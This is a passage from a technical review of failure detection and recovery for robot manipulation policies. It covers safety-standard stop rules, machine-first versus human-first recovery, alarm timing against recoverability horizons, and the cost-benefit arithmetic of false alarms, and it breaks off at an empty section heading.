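ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* (2025), the industrial robot standard known as ISO 10218-1, has separate clauses for emergency, protective and normal stops. It also has clauses on restarting, checking that a stopped robot stays still, separation monitoring and force limiting. iTeh's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2*, a catalogue entry for the companion standard on complete robot installations, lists the same three stops and minimum separation distances. IBF Solutions, a safety consultancy, says a normal stop should not accidentally drop the load and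 should give people less reason to misuse the emergency stop.

ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector for changing between modes, such as manual and automatic. It locks in each position and allows only one mode at a time. Access codes can replace the selector.

These standards apply to workplaces that keep the public out. Exclusions from part 1 include household products, healthcare robots and aids for physically impaired people (iTeh, *Robotics*, 2025). A kitchen robot or a commercial version of Assistron would fall outside it.

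### What European law requires

Standards are voluntary, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), or Machinery Regulation, is binding. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006. Its requirements bear on every stage of a handoff:

- **Stopping.** A normal stop has to bring the machine safely to a standstill and then cut the power to its motors. An operational stop leaves the power on, and the machine has to monitor that it stays stopped. An emergency stop has to work in every mode and end the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks.
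- **Restarting.** A person has to restart the machine deliberately, whatever caused the stop. A machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Releasing the emergency stop must only permit a restart, not cause one.
- **Changing mode.** The chosen mode overrides all others except the emergency stop. Where modes need different protective measures, the machine needs a lockable selector or a method that limits certain functions to certain operators.
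- **Sharing control.** If a machine has several control positions, using one has to block the others, apart from their stop controls. An on-site worker could thus stop an arm that a remote operator is steering, but not steer it at the same time.

Assistron returns control to the robot as soon as the user lets go of the joystick. Designers of such a handoff would probably have to show that the arm's next movement endangers nobody. The regulation also requires designers to avoid monitoring that demands long concentration, which is awkward for human gating.

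A safety component that uses machine learning and can change its own behaviour also has to go through a specific approval procedure. The rule covers components whose failure would endanger people, so a monitor that protects only the cup probably doesn't count. In July 2026 the European Union amended the regulation but kept the January date. The European Commission now has to add requirements for high-risk AI that apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* criticises the gap before then, when machines have no equivalent of the AI Act's duties. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that works on occupational risks, in effect answers that the general safety requirements still apply in full.

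### Predictable but blunt

The best argument for fixed handoff points is that people can check them. An inspector can read the list, place a hand 0.7 m from the moving arm and see whether it stops. Workers learn where the robot will pause. Retraining the policy doesn't move the points, whereas a monitor's threshold needs recalibrating each time. The Machinery Regulation favours this design because manufacturers have to set the limits of safety functions in their risk assessment, and the machine must not learn to exceed those limits if that could be hazardous.

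Fixed handoff points interrupt runs that are going well. Tidying the table in the Assistron study takes at least ten gripper changes, two for each of the four objects and two for the drawer handle. If the trigger works every time, the user has to step in about every 32 seconds. That is reasonable for somebody who is sitting beside the arm and wants the result, but it would be hard to justify in a warehouse. More of the interruptions also become unnecessary as policies improve. If a policy grasps correctly 95% of the time, 19 of every 20 handoffs at the grasp are unnecessary. A supervising model can instead check each contact and call a person only when it finds a fault. This saves much of the effort but brings back the possibility of a missed failure.

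Fixed points also miss trouble that starts between them. Even if the operator grips the cup on centre, it may knock against a tap on the way to the rack and begin to turn. The next handoff point is the release at the rack, and by then the cup may be on the floor. Kim and colleagues describe errors that begin when a system misreads an instruction or an image and then stay dormant until a later contact. A check at that contact could reveal the error, though perhaps too late to correct it. Some risky steps also have no obvious marker. A robot that pours water or wipes a shelf of glasses keeps its gripper closed throughout, so a trigger like Assistron's would never fire.

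### When the stop ruins the task

A protective stop has to make the situation safe for people, even if that ruins the task. If a person comes too close while the robot is pouring from a jug, for example, the arm stops with the jug tilted, and the water keeps running until the glass overflows.

The regulation covers part of this problem. It requires that a piece held by the machine not fall, even if the power or the network connection fails, and it allows certain circuits to stay live to hold parts. *STN EN ISO 10218-1* (2025), the Slovak edition of the robot standard, pairs the protective stop with the regulation's operational stop, which leaves the motors powered. An arm that stops this way can keep its grip on the jug, but the jug stays tipped. The regulation lets an emergency stop trigger protective movements where necessary, but near a person's hands, the stop may have to prevent any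 further movement of the arm.

These stops happen when people walk too close, so they can come at any point in the task. If a robot spends a tenth of its time pouring, and people come too close five times an hour at random moments, there is a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one stop in that hour interrupts a pour. A faster operator wouldn't help, because the arm can't safely move until the person steps back.

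Designers know which steps can't be paused, so they can add a handoff point before each one. The robot then lifts the jug only when nobody is near, and otherwise waits with the jug on the table. If someone walks up during the pour, the arm still has to stop.

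## The case for calling a person last

An operator who closes the gripper at every grasp is mostly doing work the robot could have done alone. Supporters of the fifth position say the same of an operator who answers every alarm. They argue that people are slow to take over and there are too few of them, so an alarm should go first to help already running on the robot's computer, such as a stronger policy, a reasoning model, or a skill for repairing a particular kind of mess. The robot should call the operator only if that help fails, and some systems never call one.

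Calling a person last is attractive partly because a program can take over faster. In the cup timeline, a remote operator who needs four seconds can't use an alarm that comes after second 2. A program that takes over the arm in half a second could still use an alarm at second 5, provided it can save the cup from the same states as a person could, which is hard to achieve.

### Who can get a robot out of trouble

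*RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao et al., 2026) collects 2,000 moments at which a simulated rollout had gone off course but could still succeed, for instance after the robot lost its grip or knocked an object aside. The simulator recreates each moment by replaying the recorded actions up to that point, and any policy can then try to finish the task from there.

A policy's success rate from a normal start was a poor predictor of its success rate from the middle of a task. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, one policy succeeded in 98.8% of rollouts from a normal start but only 48.0% of those that began at a recreated moment mid-task. π0.5 recovered best, with 64.4%, although its 94.2% success rate from a normal start was lower than the first policy's.

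On RoboTwin, a set of tasks for two-armed robots, Li and colleagues also tested policies on moments from their own rollouts. Each policy recovered 15% to 20% of its own moments, while the best of the other five recovered 58% to 70% of the same moments. The comparison somewhat favors the other policies, because the first policy had already failed each of these rollouts once and because Li and colleagues picked the best of the five afterwards. The gap is still large enough to suggest that many of these states are unrecoverable only for the policy that got into them.

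### Going back and trying again

The easiest way to help a robot is to let the same policy try again. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (Landeg and Tambe, 2026) attaches a small classifier to a VLA's internal activations, much as *SAFE* does. When the predicted chance of failure crosses a threshold, the robot pauses the policy and reverses the arm's recent movements. The policy then tries again from the earlier position.

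The test used LIBERO's longest tasks, with the same time limit for assisted and unassisted policies. With assistance, the share of failed rollouts fell from 39.0% to 31.6% for SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, from 14.7% to 7.6% for π0-FAST, and from 5.3% to 3.7% for π0.5.

The method also reverses the gripper's commands, so an arm that retraces its path past the grasp opens its fingers roughly where it closed them. This could put the badly gripped cup back on the table. It can't help once the cup has fallen, because the method doesn't return objects to their places. Li and colleagues tested an idealised version, in which the simulator put back the objects as well as the arm. Starting π0.5 from 30 steps before each recreated moment raised its recovery rate on LIBERO from 64.4% to 74.0%.

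Automatic help can also spoil rollouts that were going well. If a policy succeeds in a share S of rollouts and fails in a share F, and the helper rescues a fraction c of the failures but spoils a fraction b of the successes, the success rate changes by

c × F − b × S

On one of LIBERO's easier sets of tasks, π0.5 succeeded 99.2% of the time without help. Rescuing every failure would gain 0.8 points, while spoiling 1% of the successes would lose about 1 point. So as policies improve, a helper has to spoil far fewer successes to be worth having. Landeg and Tambe found one setting that lowered the success rate even on the longest tasks. With a low threshold and retreats of up to 150 steps, π0.5 succeeded 92.8% of the time, compared with 94.7% without help. They suggest that frequent long retreats may have used up too much of the time limit.

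### Switching to a stronger policy

A second attempt doesn't give the policy any new abilities. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) instead lets a small policy control the robot, with a larger one ready to take over. In the main test, the small policy was SmolVLA, with 450 million parameters, and the large one was a version of π0.5 with 4.1 billion, which takes far more compute to run.

At each step, a small network called a probe reads the activations of one layer of the small policy and outputs a risk score. Chen trained the probe only on the first 30% of each rollout, so it had to predict failures, not just recognise them. Its AUROC in that window was 0.76. A switch becomes possible when the score crosses a threshold, which Chen calibrated on successful rollouts so that about 10% of their steps would trigger falsely.

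Further rules restrict switching. The probe can't trigger a switch in the first fifth of a rollout, because early interventions may disrupt attempts that would have worked. It can trigger on at most 5% of the steps. The switch waits until the current chunk of ten actions ends, so that it doesn't cut a movement short. The large policy then keeps control for at least three chunks and returns it once the score has stayed below a second, lower threshold.

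Chen ran 700 simulated rollouts under each condition, with matching starting states. The small policy alone failed in 646 of its 700. Two comparison conditions used the large policy about as much as AEGIS did but ignored the probe. One copied AEGIS's typical timing within a rollout, and the other chose steps at random.

| Condition | Failures recovered | Successes spoiled (of 54) |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS | 10.1% | 10 |
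| Same use of the large policy, blind to the probe | 4.6% | 17 |
| Random triggers | 5.1% | 10 |
| Rollback and retry | 15.5% | – |
| Large policy throughout | 31.9% | – |

AEGIS recovered about twice as many failures as blind or random switching while the large policy was active on 38% of steps, so the probe seems to pick better moments than chance. The size of the benefit is less certain because repeating a rollout in LIBERO doesn't always give the same result. When Chen recomputed the comparison with alternative runs of the same starting states, AEGIS stayed ahead every time, but its typical lead fell from about 5 points to under 3.

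The other rows are less encouraging for calling in a stronger policy. Rolling back and retrying recovered more failures than AEGIS, but it's hard to know what to conclude from this because Chen mostly describes the condition as a retry by the small policy and in one place as a run of a strong policy. The large policy also did far worse than expected, succeeding 36% of the time in the main test after about 95% in an earlier pilot on the same set of tasks. AEGIS left 581 of the 646 failures unrecovered, and Chen describes no point at which the system would call a person about them.

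### Asking a reasoning model

Some failures come from a wrong decision. Shen and colleagues audited a VLA called Xiaomi-Robotics-1 and estimated that 43% of its failures came from acting on the wrong object or losing track of the steps. A large reasoning model can often detect such a mistake from the pictures and the instruction, but it is too slow and expensive to run before every movement.

Cen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning on Call*, use a smaller learned monitor to decide when to consult one. The monitor estimates how far the robot has got with the current subtask and whether it is time for the next. Three kinds of event lead to a call:

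- **Transition.** The monitor estimates that the current subtask is over and proposes the next one.
- **Progress.** Over the last 64 steps, estimated progress has dropped sharply, gone back and forth, or stalled.
- **Contact.** The policy is about to close the gripper on something or let go of it.

The contact trigger resembles Assistron's, except that the call goes to a model instead of the user. While the model runs, the robot holds back its planned movements. The model may approve them, or it may have the robot carry out only the first few before checking again. It can also adjust the hand's position or the gripper command over one to five steps. The largest intervention is a full takeover, in which the model steers the robot until it has checked the outcome of the subtask. Separately, the model can keep the robot on the current subtask or choose a different one.

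On nine simulated tasks that require the robot to remember earlier events, the full system succeeded in 98.1% of rollouts, compared with 63.7% for the same policy with the monitor but without the reasoning model. Cen and colleagues also compared their system with one in which a reasoning model reviews the policy's proposals throughout the task. Reasoning on Call succeeded in 99.6% of a smaller set of trials, compared with 75.6% for the other system, and used 65% fewer tokens, although the two systems used different reasoning models.

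The gain was smaller on a real robot arm, which was tested on three tasks with ten trials each. The full system succeeded in 22 of 30 trials, the version without the reasoning model in 17, and the policy alone in 9. Most of the remaining failures were difficult grasps that the reasoning model tried and failed to correct. A person might have managed some of them, but the system has no step for calling one.

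Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Body and Soul*, built RoboHarness-Zero, in which a VLM (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the main test) supervises an unmodified VLA. By default, the VLM checks the robot every eight seconds of simulated motion. If the robot isn't making progress, the VLM first rewords the instruction. It may steer the arm itself only after two confirmed physical failures in the same part of the task, such as two missed grasps, or sooner if the robot drops something, moves unsafely or takes the wrong object. In one example, the instruction called for a tool to peel a cucumber, and the robot went for a knife. The VLM reworded the instruction to describe the peeler by its green handle, but the robot delivered the knife anyway. The VLM then moved the gripper to the peeler and returned control to the VLA, which finished the task.

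Across 200 simulated kitchen scenes, the supervisor raised the success rate from 57.5% to 70.5%. It rescued 37 of the 85 rollouts that the VLA failed alone, including 11 of the 29 decision failures and 24 of the 50 execution failures. Surprisingly, the supervisor, a reasoning model, did slightly better on the execution failures. Luck probably explains part of this, since many of them were on tasks that the VLA sometimes completes. When Shen and colleagues ran the VLA without the supervisor and repeated the original instruction every eight seconds, it solved 17 of the 85.

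With the supervisor, the robot failed in 11 of the 115 scenes that the VLA had solved alone, and the supervisor had intervened in all 11. In three of them, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover software then kept the gripper closed, preventing a second try. In two others, the first takeover used about half of the time limit. All 11 also failed in the test without a supervisor, so some might have been lost anyway. Still, takeovers often failed. The robot succeeded in 20 of the 65 scenes with a takeover, compared with 19 of the 31 in which the supervisor only reworded the instruction. This comparison is slightly biased against takeovers because they generally follow harder failures.

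The simulator also leaves out the effects of delay, because simulated objects don't move while the robot waits for the VLM. That waiting took up 87% of the running time, and the average task involved 57 seconds of motion. If a real robot moved at the same speed and spent the same share of its time waiting, the delays would add more than six minutes to the average task. That would be acceptable if every object were resting on the table, but not if a cup were slipping out of the gripper.

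### Recovery skills with a person behind them

*Recova* is the only system discussed here that calls a person as its last step, and most of the evidence for it on physical tasks comes from real robots. It uses one policy for the task and another for recoveries, such as pushing down a ring that has caught on the tip of a peg. A coding agent works out many of these recoveries in a simulated copy of the workstation, where failures do no physical damage, and operators demonstrate others.

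When the monitor decides to intervene, the order of resort depends on the scene:

1. If the policy has stalled but has not disturbed anything, the operator gets the call immediately and finishes the task.
2. If something is out of place and the recovery policy has learned a suitable skill, it makes one attempt.
3. If there is no such skill, or the attempt fails, the operator repairs the scene and the task policy starts again.
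4. After two interventions in a row on the same task, the operator does the whole of the next attempt, so that the robot doesn't go round in circles.

The team tested it on packing a pencil box, stacking rings, and drawing and discarding mahjong tiles, with 20 trials of each of the four tasks. The task policy succeeded in 62 of 80 trials after retraining on the collected data, and in 70 when it could also use the recovery policy. The eight successes added by automatic recovery are useful, but far fewer than the 43 added by retraining. On the tile-drawing task, operators took over in seven of eight attempts in the first round of data collection and in none of seven in the fourth.

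A slipping cup would hit the floor before the monitor's first verdict, whereas a stuck ring would still be stuck when the operator got the call. The monitor waits ten seconds between checks and takes a median of 4.5 seconds to return a verdict on whether to intervene, so if a ring gets stuck just after a check, the verdict may come 14.5 seconds later. The recovery attempt can then use its full 50 seconds, plus five pauses of about 5.5 seconds while the monitor checks the scene. The operator could therefore get the call about 92 seconds after the ring got stuck, not counting the time the arm needs to return to its starting position.

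### What a failed attempt costs

Trying the machine first adds a term to the timing condition:

alarm time + time spent on machine attempts + takeover delay ≤ recoverability horizon

In the cup example, the alarm comes at second 2. A remote operator who needs four seconds to take over leaves the robot no time to try to fix the problem itself, while an operator next to the robot who needs only one second leaves it three. If the robot can put the cup down first, this time limit no longer applies, as long as its attempts do no damage.

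In *LIBERO-Recover*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gathered 2,178 failure states from simulated rollouts by several robot models and sorted them by what recovery requires. The easiest need the robot to repeat the same action, and others need it to change its grasp or put an object right first. The hardest need it to clear away something the task doesn't mention, such as an object it has knocked into the way. On one set of tasks, the highest recovery rate was 56% for the easiest failures and 12% for the hardest, and no model achieved both. On LIBERO-100, the largest set, all six models tested scored 0% on the hardest kind. Liu and colleagues also observed that models without recovery skills tend to repeat a failed action, often with worsening consequences. Four people steering the simulated robot recorded 3,184 recoveries from 413 failure states, so a person may be able to recover from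 a state that these models can't.

Let p be the chance that a person saves the task if the alarm goes straight to them, c the chance that the machine saves it, and p′ the chance that a person saves it after the machine has failed. Going to the machine first saves more tasks when

c + (1 − c) × p′ > p

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.4, p′ has to be above about 0.83 for calling the person last to succeed more often than calling them first. If failed attempts leave the person's chances at 0.9, the total success rate rises to 0.94, and the operator gets 40% fewer calls. If the chances drop to 0.5 because the cup is lying under the rack, the total falls to 0.70. None of these studies reports p′. *Recova* comes closest, because its operators take over after failed recoveries, but its published results don't separate those cases from the other interventions.

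A system also needs a rule for when to stop trying:

| System | Limit on machine help | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Backtrack | three retreats per rollout | the policy carries on alone |
| AEGIS | triggers on at most 5% of steps | the small policy takes over again when the risk score falls |
| Reasoning on Call | a takeover lasts until the model has checked the subtask's outcome | the policy resumes |
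| RoboHarness-Zero | 1.5 times the skill's usual duration, or 25 seconds if unknown; stops after 7.5 seconds without progress, a drop or an unsafe motion | the VLA resumes |
| *Recova* | one attempt of up to 50 seconds | the operator takes over |

RoboHarness-Zero has the most sensible limits for a robot holding something, because it ends an attempt that isn't working and allows a short extension if the object is secure and on its way to its destination. But after it ends an attempt, it returns control to the VLA that got into trouble. In 48 of the 200 scenes, the VLA failed both alone and with the supervisor, which had intervened in 46 of them. In a real kitchen, the robot would need to call a person at those points.

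None of these limits depends on how long a person would need to take over or how long the task can still be saved. *Recova* allows the same 50 seconds for a jammed pencil as for anything else. Designers could avoid the delay by alerting the operator when the machine starts its attempt, so that the operator is ready if it fails. But every attempt would then take some of the operator's attention, including those that succeed without help.

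## Whether alarms come in time and are worth acting on

A correct alarm during the cup task may still not help, either because it comes too late to save the cup or because false alarms waste more of the robot's time than correct ones save. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured both effects with RESCUE, a method that restores a saved moment of a simulated rollout and tries different responses from there.

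### Replaying one moment many times

They ran two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, on a set of LIBERO's tabletop tasks and on LIBERO-Plus, which repeats such tasks under altered conditions. Of the 1,562 rollouts, 262 failed. The simulator saved the complete state of the robot, scene and policy each time the policy replanned. They then ran 128,340 replays, which they call branches, from 10,083 of these checkpoints.

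Each branch tests one of two responses. Under "continue", the policy carries on. Under "recover", the arm follows a fixed script of 20 or 30 steps, whatever went wrong. It freezes for 8 steps, lowers and releases the object if the gripper was closing on one, backs away and returns control to the policy. Continuing can save a failed rollout because the branches add small random changes to the arm's movements. Without that noise, continuing repeated the failure in all 61 rollouts that the researchers could replay exactly.

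The branches let them put numbers into a formal definition of the recoverability horizon:

Q(s, a) = probability of finishing the task in the time left, if the robot makes response a in state s

V(s) = the highest Q(s, a) among the available responses

H = the latest checkpoint t at which V(s at t) ≥ τ

Here τ is the required probability of success, set at 0.5. If no checkpoint reaches τ, the rollout has no horizon. Each estimate starts with four branches and gets 16 if it falls near the boundary. The estimate is deliberately cautious, so two successes in four branches do not count as reaching 0.5, but three do.

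### A horizon belongs to a state and a response

The same failures looked much more or less hopeless depending on the response.

| Policy and tasks | Failures | Savable by continuing | Savable by the recovery script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, LIBERO-Plus | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

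In the top row, at least one of the two responses could save 34 of the 66 failures, and 20 of those could be saved only because the robot had the script. The other 32 had no checkpoint from which either response worked half the time. Someone who saw only the robot's state, without knowing what help was available, could not tell which group a given moment belonged to.

The script also moved the horizon later, by a median of 40 steps across the thirteen failures that had one under both responses. But the script was a poor choice for the weakened policies, because it probably wasted time and disturbed scenes that those policies could have handled by trying again.

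Each branch gets only the time left in its rollout, so a state late in the rollout may be lost only because time is about to run out. In a side test, giving π0.5 a fresh allowance of time moved the horizon later by a median of 30 steps in the 27 failures that had a horizon under both time limits, although the researchers ran that test before correcting an error in how they replayed noisy camera images. In 8 of 20 failures that they branched more heavily, the script's chances fell and later rose again, for example from below τ to above it. They therefore define the horizon as the latest savable checkpoint and do not assume that every earlier one is savable too.

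Neither response involves a person. Handing control to an operator would be another response with its own horizon, which this experiment did not measure.

### Most alarms came after the horizon, and so did random ones

Among the 14 OpenVLA-OFT failures that continuing could save, the median horizon was step 44 of 220, about 7 steps after the first attempt at a grasp. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues compared this with the alarms of four kinds of monitor:

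- a count of how long the hand has gone without moving more than a centimetre between checks
- a measure of how jerky the commanded movements are
- the disagreement between several sampled movements, for π0.5 only
- a classifier built like *SAFE*, for OpenVLA-OFT only

When the response was to continue, every monitor raised more than half of its alarms after the horizon, counting only failures that had both an alarm and a horizon.

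A random alarm does no better. If the horizon is step 44, 176 of the 220 steps come after it, so an alarm at a random step is late 80% of the time. For the horizons measured on OpenVLA-OFT, a random alarm would be late about 73% of the time. On LIBERO-Plus, the *SAFE*-style classifier was late about as often as chance would predict. The late alarms therefore aren't evidence that these monitors are unusually slow, because the horizon comes so early that few signals could come before it. Even so, a robot that carries on until such an alarm has usually waited too long.

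Other studies report early alarms, but most of them count an alarm as early if it comes before the moment when a person would call the rollout a failure. *FailureSpot* (2026), a detector trained with few hand-labelled time steps, raises its alarms before the average labelled onset of failure. Alarms from *SAFE* also tend to come before the time a human annotator marked, but when a robot got stuck or kept missing a grasp, the annotators marked the failure only after a few seconds or a few tries. An alarm can come before such a label and still come after the horizon, which can pass well before the object drops. Shangguan et al. and Liu et al. avoid this problem by comparing alarm times with the last moment when a stop or repair still worked.

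*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has the most encouraging results on timing. It compares several ways of training VLA-TuG, a monitor that reads a VLA's activations. When every step of a failed rollout is labelled "failure", a monitor mostly learns what a failed scene looks like. Training on the steps just before the failure began, and leaving out everything after that point, raised early detection on new tasks by up to 30% over the best learned alternative, at the same false alarm rate.

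Podolinsky and colleagues also go beyond the usual guarantee, which covers only false alarms. They choose a threshold that, with high probability, keeps the share of successes with an alarm below a maximum and the share of failures with an alarm before the onset above a minimum. They define the onset as the moment of an obvious mistake or a stall that calls for intervention, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that an alarm before the onset also meets the horizon. On tasks unlike those used for calibration, the false alarm limit still held in 40% to 86% of the runs for which they could certify a threshold, compared with at most 21% for other monitors. They report that steering the policy after an alarm can raise success on a real robot.

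### Long rollouts make monitors look accurate

All 262 failures in the *RESCUE* rollouts ran to the 220-step limit, while successful rollouts ended when the task was done, typically after about 100 steps. A score that only counts the chunks the robot has carried out therefore separates failures from successes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. This score is useless as a warning because the final count isn't known until the rollout ends.

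Differences in rollout length affect evaluations of real monitors because many evaluations keep only the highest score from each rollout. Suppose a monitor outputs random numbers, with 13 checks in a successful rollout and 28 in a failed one. The highest of the 41 numbers is equally likely to come from any check, so it comes from the failure 28 times in 41. The monitor therefore has an AUROC of 0.68 from rollout length alone. Using running totals instead of the highest score makes the effect larger.

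*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how rollout length distorts the scores of warning signals. It ran OpenVLA-OFT on 500 simulated rollouts, with a median of 13 checks per success and 28 per failure. It scored several signals over whole rollouts and again over the first five checks, which every rollout reaches. A comparison of successive action chunks, similar to the one used by Seligmann and colleagues, had an AUROC of 1.000 over whole rollouts and 0.629 over the first five checks. For the disagreement between movements computed from slightly altered camera images, the AUROC fell from 0.959 to 0.444. With only 14 failures, none of the scores for the first five checks differed reliably from chance, so this test can show that length inflated the scores but not that the signals are worthless.

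A second set of 500 rollouts, with an extra mug on the table as a distraction, had 51 failures. At each check, Li and colleagues measured how well a signal separated future failures from future successes among the rollouts still running. These had all lasted equally long, so length couldn't distinguish them. The change in the policy's movement when they reworded the instruction was informative from the first check, but its AUROC was only about 0.6. Catching 80% of the failures over the first five checks with this signal would have meant false alarms in about two thirds of the successes. The chunk comparison was at chance until about the eighth check and reached an AUROC of 0.70 or more by the twelfth, when many successful rollouts were nearly finished. The later figures also include only the slower successes, because the quick ones had already ended.

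Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues saw a similar fall when they limited scores to an early part of each rollout. The AUROC of the monitor that counts steps without progress dropped from 0.979 to 0.637. Neither team audited earlier papers for the problem, and some of those papers, including *SAFE*, already use an early window. For other monitors, a high AUROC is little evidence of warning ability unless successful and failed rollouts were scored over the same length of time.

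### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Even a timely alarm is worth acting on only if the benefit outweighs the burden of responding. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate this for the simplest response, a reset, which means stopping, putting everything back and starting again. They use the burden of one reset as the unit and count the time for a median successful rollout as 0.1, so a reset is equivalent to the time for ten such rollouts.

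Suppose the alarm goes off in a rollout that would have failed. The robot would have needed a reset and a new attempt anyway, so the alarm saves only the remaining steps:

saving = c × (T_f − t_d)

In a rollout that would have succeeded, the robot loses the work done so far, pays for a reset and has to complete the task from the beginning. It avoids only the steps it would still have needed:

loss = Δ + C_never, where Δ = 1 + c × (t_fa − T_s)

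If a share p of rollouts would fail, the alarms break even when the losses on successes equal the savings on failures:

(1 − p) × f × (Δ + C_never) = p × d × c × (T_f − t_d)

Solving for f gives the highest false alarm rate that is still worth having:

f\* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × c × (T_f − t_d) / (Δ + C_never)

The values below are for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus, with the monitor that counts steps without progress.

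| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | share of rollouts that fail if nobody intervenes | 0.1372 |
| d | share of failures that set off an alarm | 0.879 |
| c | cost of one step, in resets (0.1 / 97) | 0.00103 |
| T_f | length of a failed rollout | 220 steps |
| t_d | average time of the alarm in a failure | step 133.0 |
| t_fa | average time of a false alarm | step 61.9 |
| T_s | average length that the interrupted successes would have had | 116.0 steps |
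| C_never | average cost of completing a task without ever intervening | 0.2972 resets |

An alarm in a failure saves 87 steps, worth 0.09 resets. A false alarm costs 0.944 + 0.297 = 1.24 resets. Therefore

f\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 0.0897 / 1.241 = 0.0101, or 1.01%

In 1,000 rollouts, the monitor would catch about 121 of the 137 failures and save 10.8 resets. Nine false alarms would cancel that saving. The threshold was set to interrupt 5% of successes, but on new rollouts it interrupted 7.25%. That is about 63 successes in 1,000 rollouts, losing 78 resets. The net loss is 0.08 resets per completed task, so the robot would have done better without the monitor.

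Even a detector that recognised every failure at step 0 would save time only if it raised false alarms in no more than about 3% of successful rollouts, because a whole failed rollout takes just 0.23 times as long as a reset.

The other monitors were no better than never intervening on LIBERO-Plus either. The *SAFE*-style classifier ranked failures well, but a threshold meant to interrupt 5% of successes interrupted 26.5% of them on new tasks. A monitor based on disagreement between π0.5's sampled movements interrupted only 2.3% of successes and still did slightly worse than never intervening. Across 15 pairings of a monitor with a test set, five standard measures of accuracy and timing were favourable in 61 of 75 cases. The metric of Seligmann and colleagues, which combines accuracy with detection time, was favourable for all 15. Measured by cost, though, none of the 15 was better than never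 intervening.

Responding to the same alarms with the recovery script, which is less burdensome than a reset, cut the losses by a factor of 3 to 13, but even then no monitor showed a clear gain on LIBERO-Plus. Monitoring also did better when the policy failed more often. On a weakened policy that failed in 34% of rollouts, the *SAFE*-style monitor with resets beat never intervening by at most 0.04 resets per task.

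### The price of a reset

The result depends on counting one reset as a loss equal to ten successful rollouts. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues varied this figure from 2 to 20 rollouts, and the progress monitor produced a net loss every time. In some settings a reset is a much smaller loss. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026), in *Practice Is Not Free*, timed a small self-built arm that moved a cube into a tray and back again. A successful move into the tray took a median of 23.8 seconds, while a reset on request took 8.8 seconds of a person's time, or about a third as long.

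Putting that ratio into the break-even formula, with the other *RESCUE* values unchanged, raises f\* from 1% to about 10%. The progress monitor's 7.25% would then be below the break-even point, though this is only a rough guide because it combines two experiments. The 8.8 seconds also leave out the burden of being interrupted. If the person has to walk across a warehouse, the total burden is closer to the simulated one.

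Even when a reset takes little effort, an alarm isn't worth acting on if it doesn't help predict failure. Telrandhe and Sharma compared a robot that kept trying as long as it could reach the cube with one that also called a person after two failures in a row. The robot that kept trying succeeded in 79% of attempts and the other in 66%. With three sessions of one and two of the other, the difference could be chance, and most of the extra human time went on cubes that had been knocked out of reach. Failures didn't come in streaks. After a failed attempt to put the cube in the tray, the next attempt succeeded 8 times out of 13 (62%), compared with 60% for all such attempts. Two failures in a row were therefore no reason to expect a third, and the person's help made almost no difference.

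### When a failure breaks something

Every failure in the *RESCUE* rollouts was a timeout in a simulator, so the robot wasted some steps but broke nothing. The break-even formula can also account for physical damage, such as when a kitchen robot drops a full glass.

The following calculation is an extension of the formula and not a result from *RESCUE*. Suppose each failure that the robot does not stop does damage worth D resets. Stopping a failure then saves D as well as the remaining steps. The loss from a false alarm also rises a little, because the new attempt may itself fail and do damage:

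f\* = [p / (1 − p)] × d × [c × (T_f − t_d) + D] / [Δ + C_never + D × p / (1 − p)]

With D = 1 and everything else unchanged,

f\* = 0.159 × 0.879 × 1.0897 / 1.400 = 0.109, or about 11%

The monitor that lost money with a 7.25% false alarm rate would now save money. The same formula shows how quickly the limit changes, and what happens if only half of the alarms come before the damage.

| Damage per failure | Break-even rate, all alarms in time | Break-even rate, half in time |
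|---|---|---|
| none | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.25 resets | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 1 reset | 10.9% | 5.9% |
| 5 resets | 34.9% | 17.8% |

If damage costs as much as one reset and half of the alarms come too late, the limit is 5.9% and the monitor loses money again. A late alarm still saves some steps when the failure is a timeout, but it saves very little once a glass has fallen. Timing therefore matters most for failures that cause damage, which are also the ones that justify frequent alarms.

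One alarm threshold can't suit both a plastic cup and a full glass. If dropping a plastic cup wastes a few seconds, the robot should call for help only when it is nearly certain to fail. With a full glass, it makes sense to interrupt a fifth or more of the rollouts that would have succeeded, if the alarms come early. The team that deploys the robot has to specify how serious each kind of failure is.

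Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, reach a similar conclusion about a robot that has failed and must either attempt a repair based on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. In their simulated cases, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 10 more, and a question costs 3. The person answers correctly 80% of the time. Under these assumptions, the robot should ask whenever its own diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. If a question costs 1, this limit rises to 82%, and if it costs 6, the limit falls to 24%. If instead a wrong repair costs an extra 30, the limit is also 82%, and if it costs an extra 2, the robot should never ask.

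Pathak and Krishna tested six vision-language models, which asked about equally often when a question cost four times as much. The models' stated confidence was unrelated to whether they were right. The models also lacked the right evidence to identify why a grasp failed. The best image classifier identified the cause 55% of the time, whereas a classifier that used the robot's force measurements did so 99% of the time. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on measured accuracy and stated costs.

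### Accurate predictions that lower success

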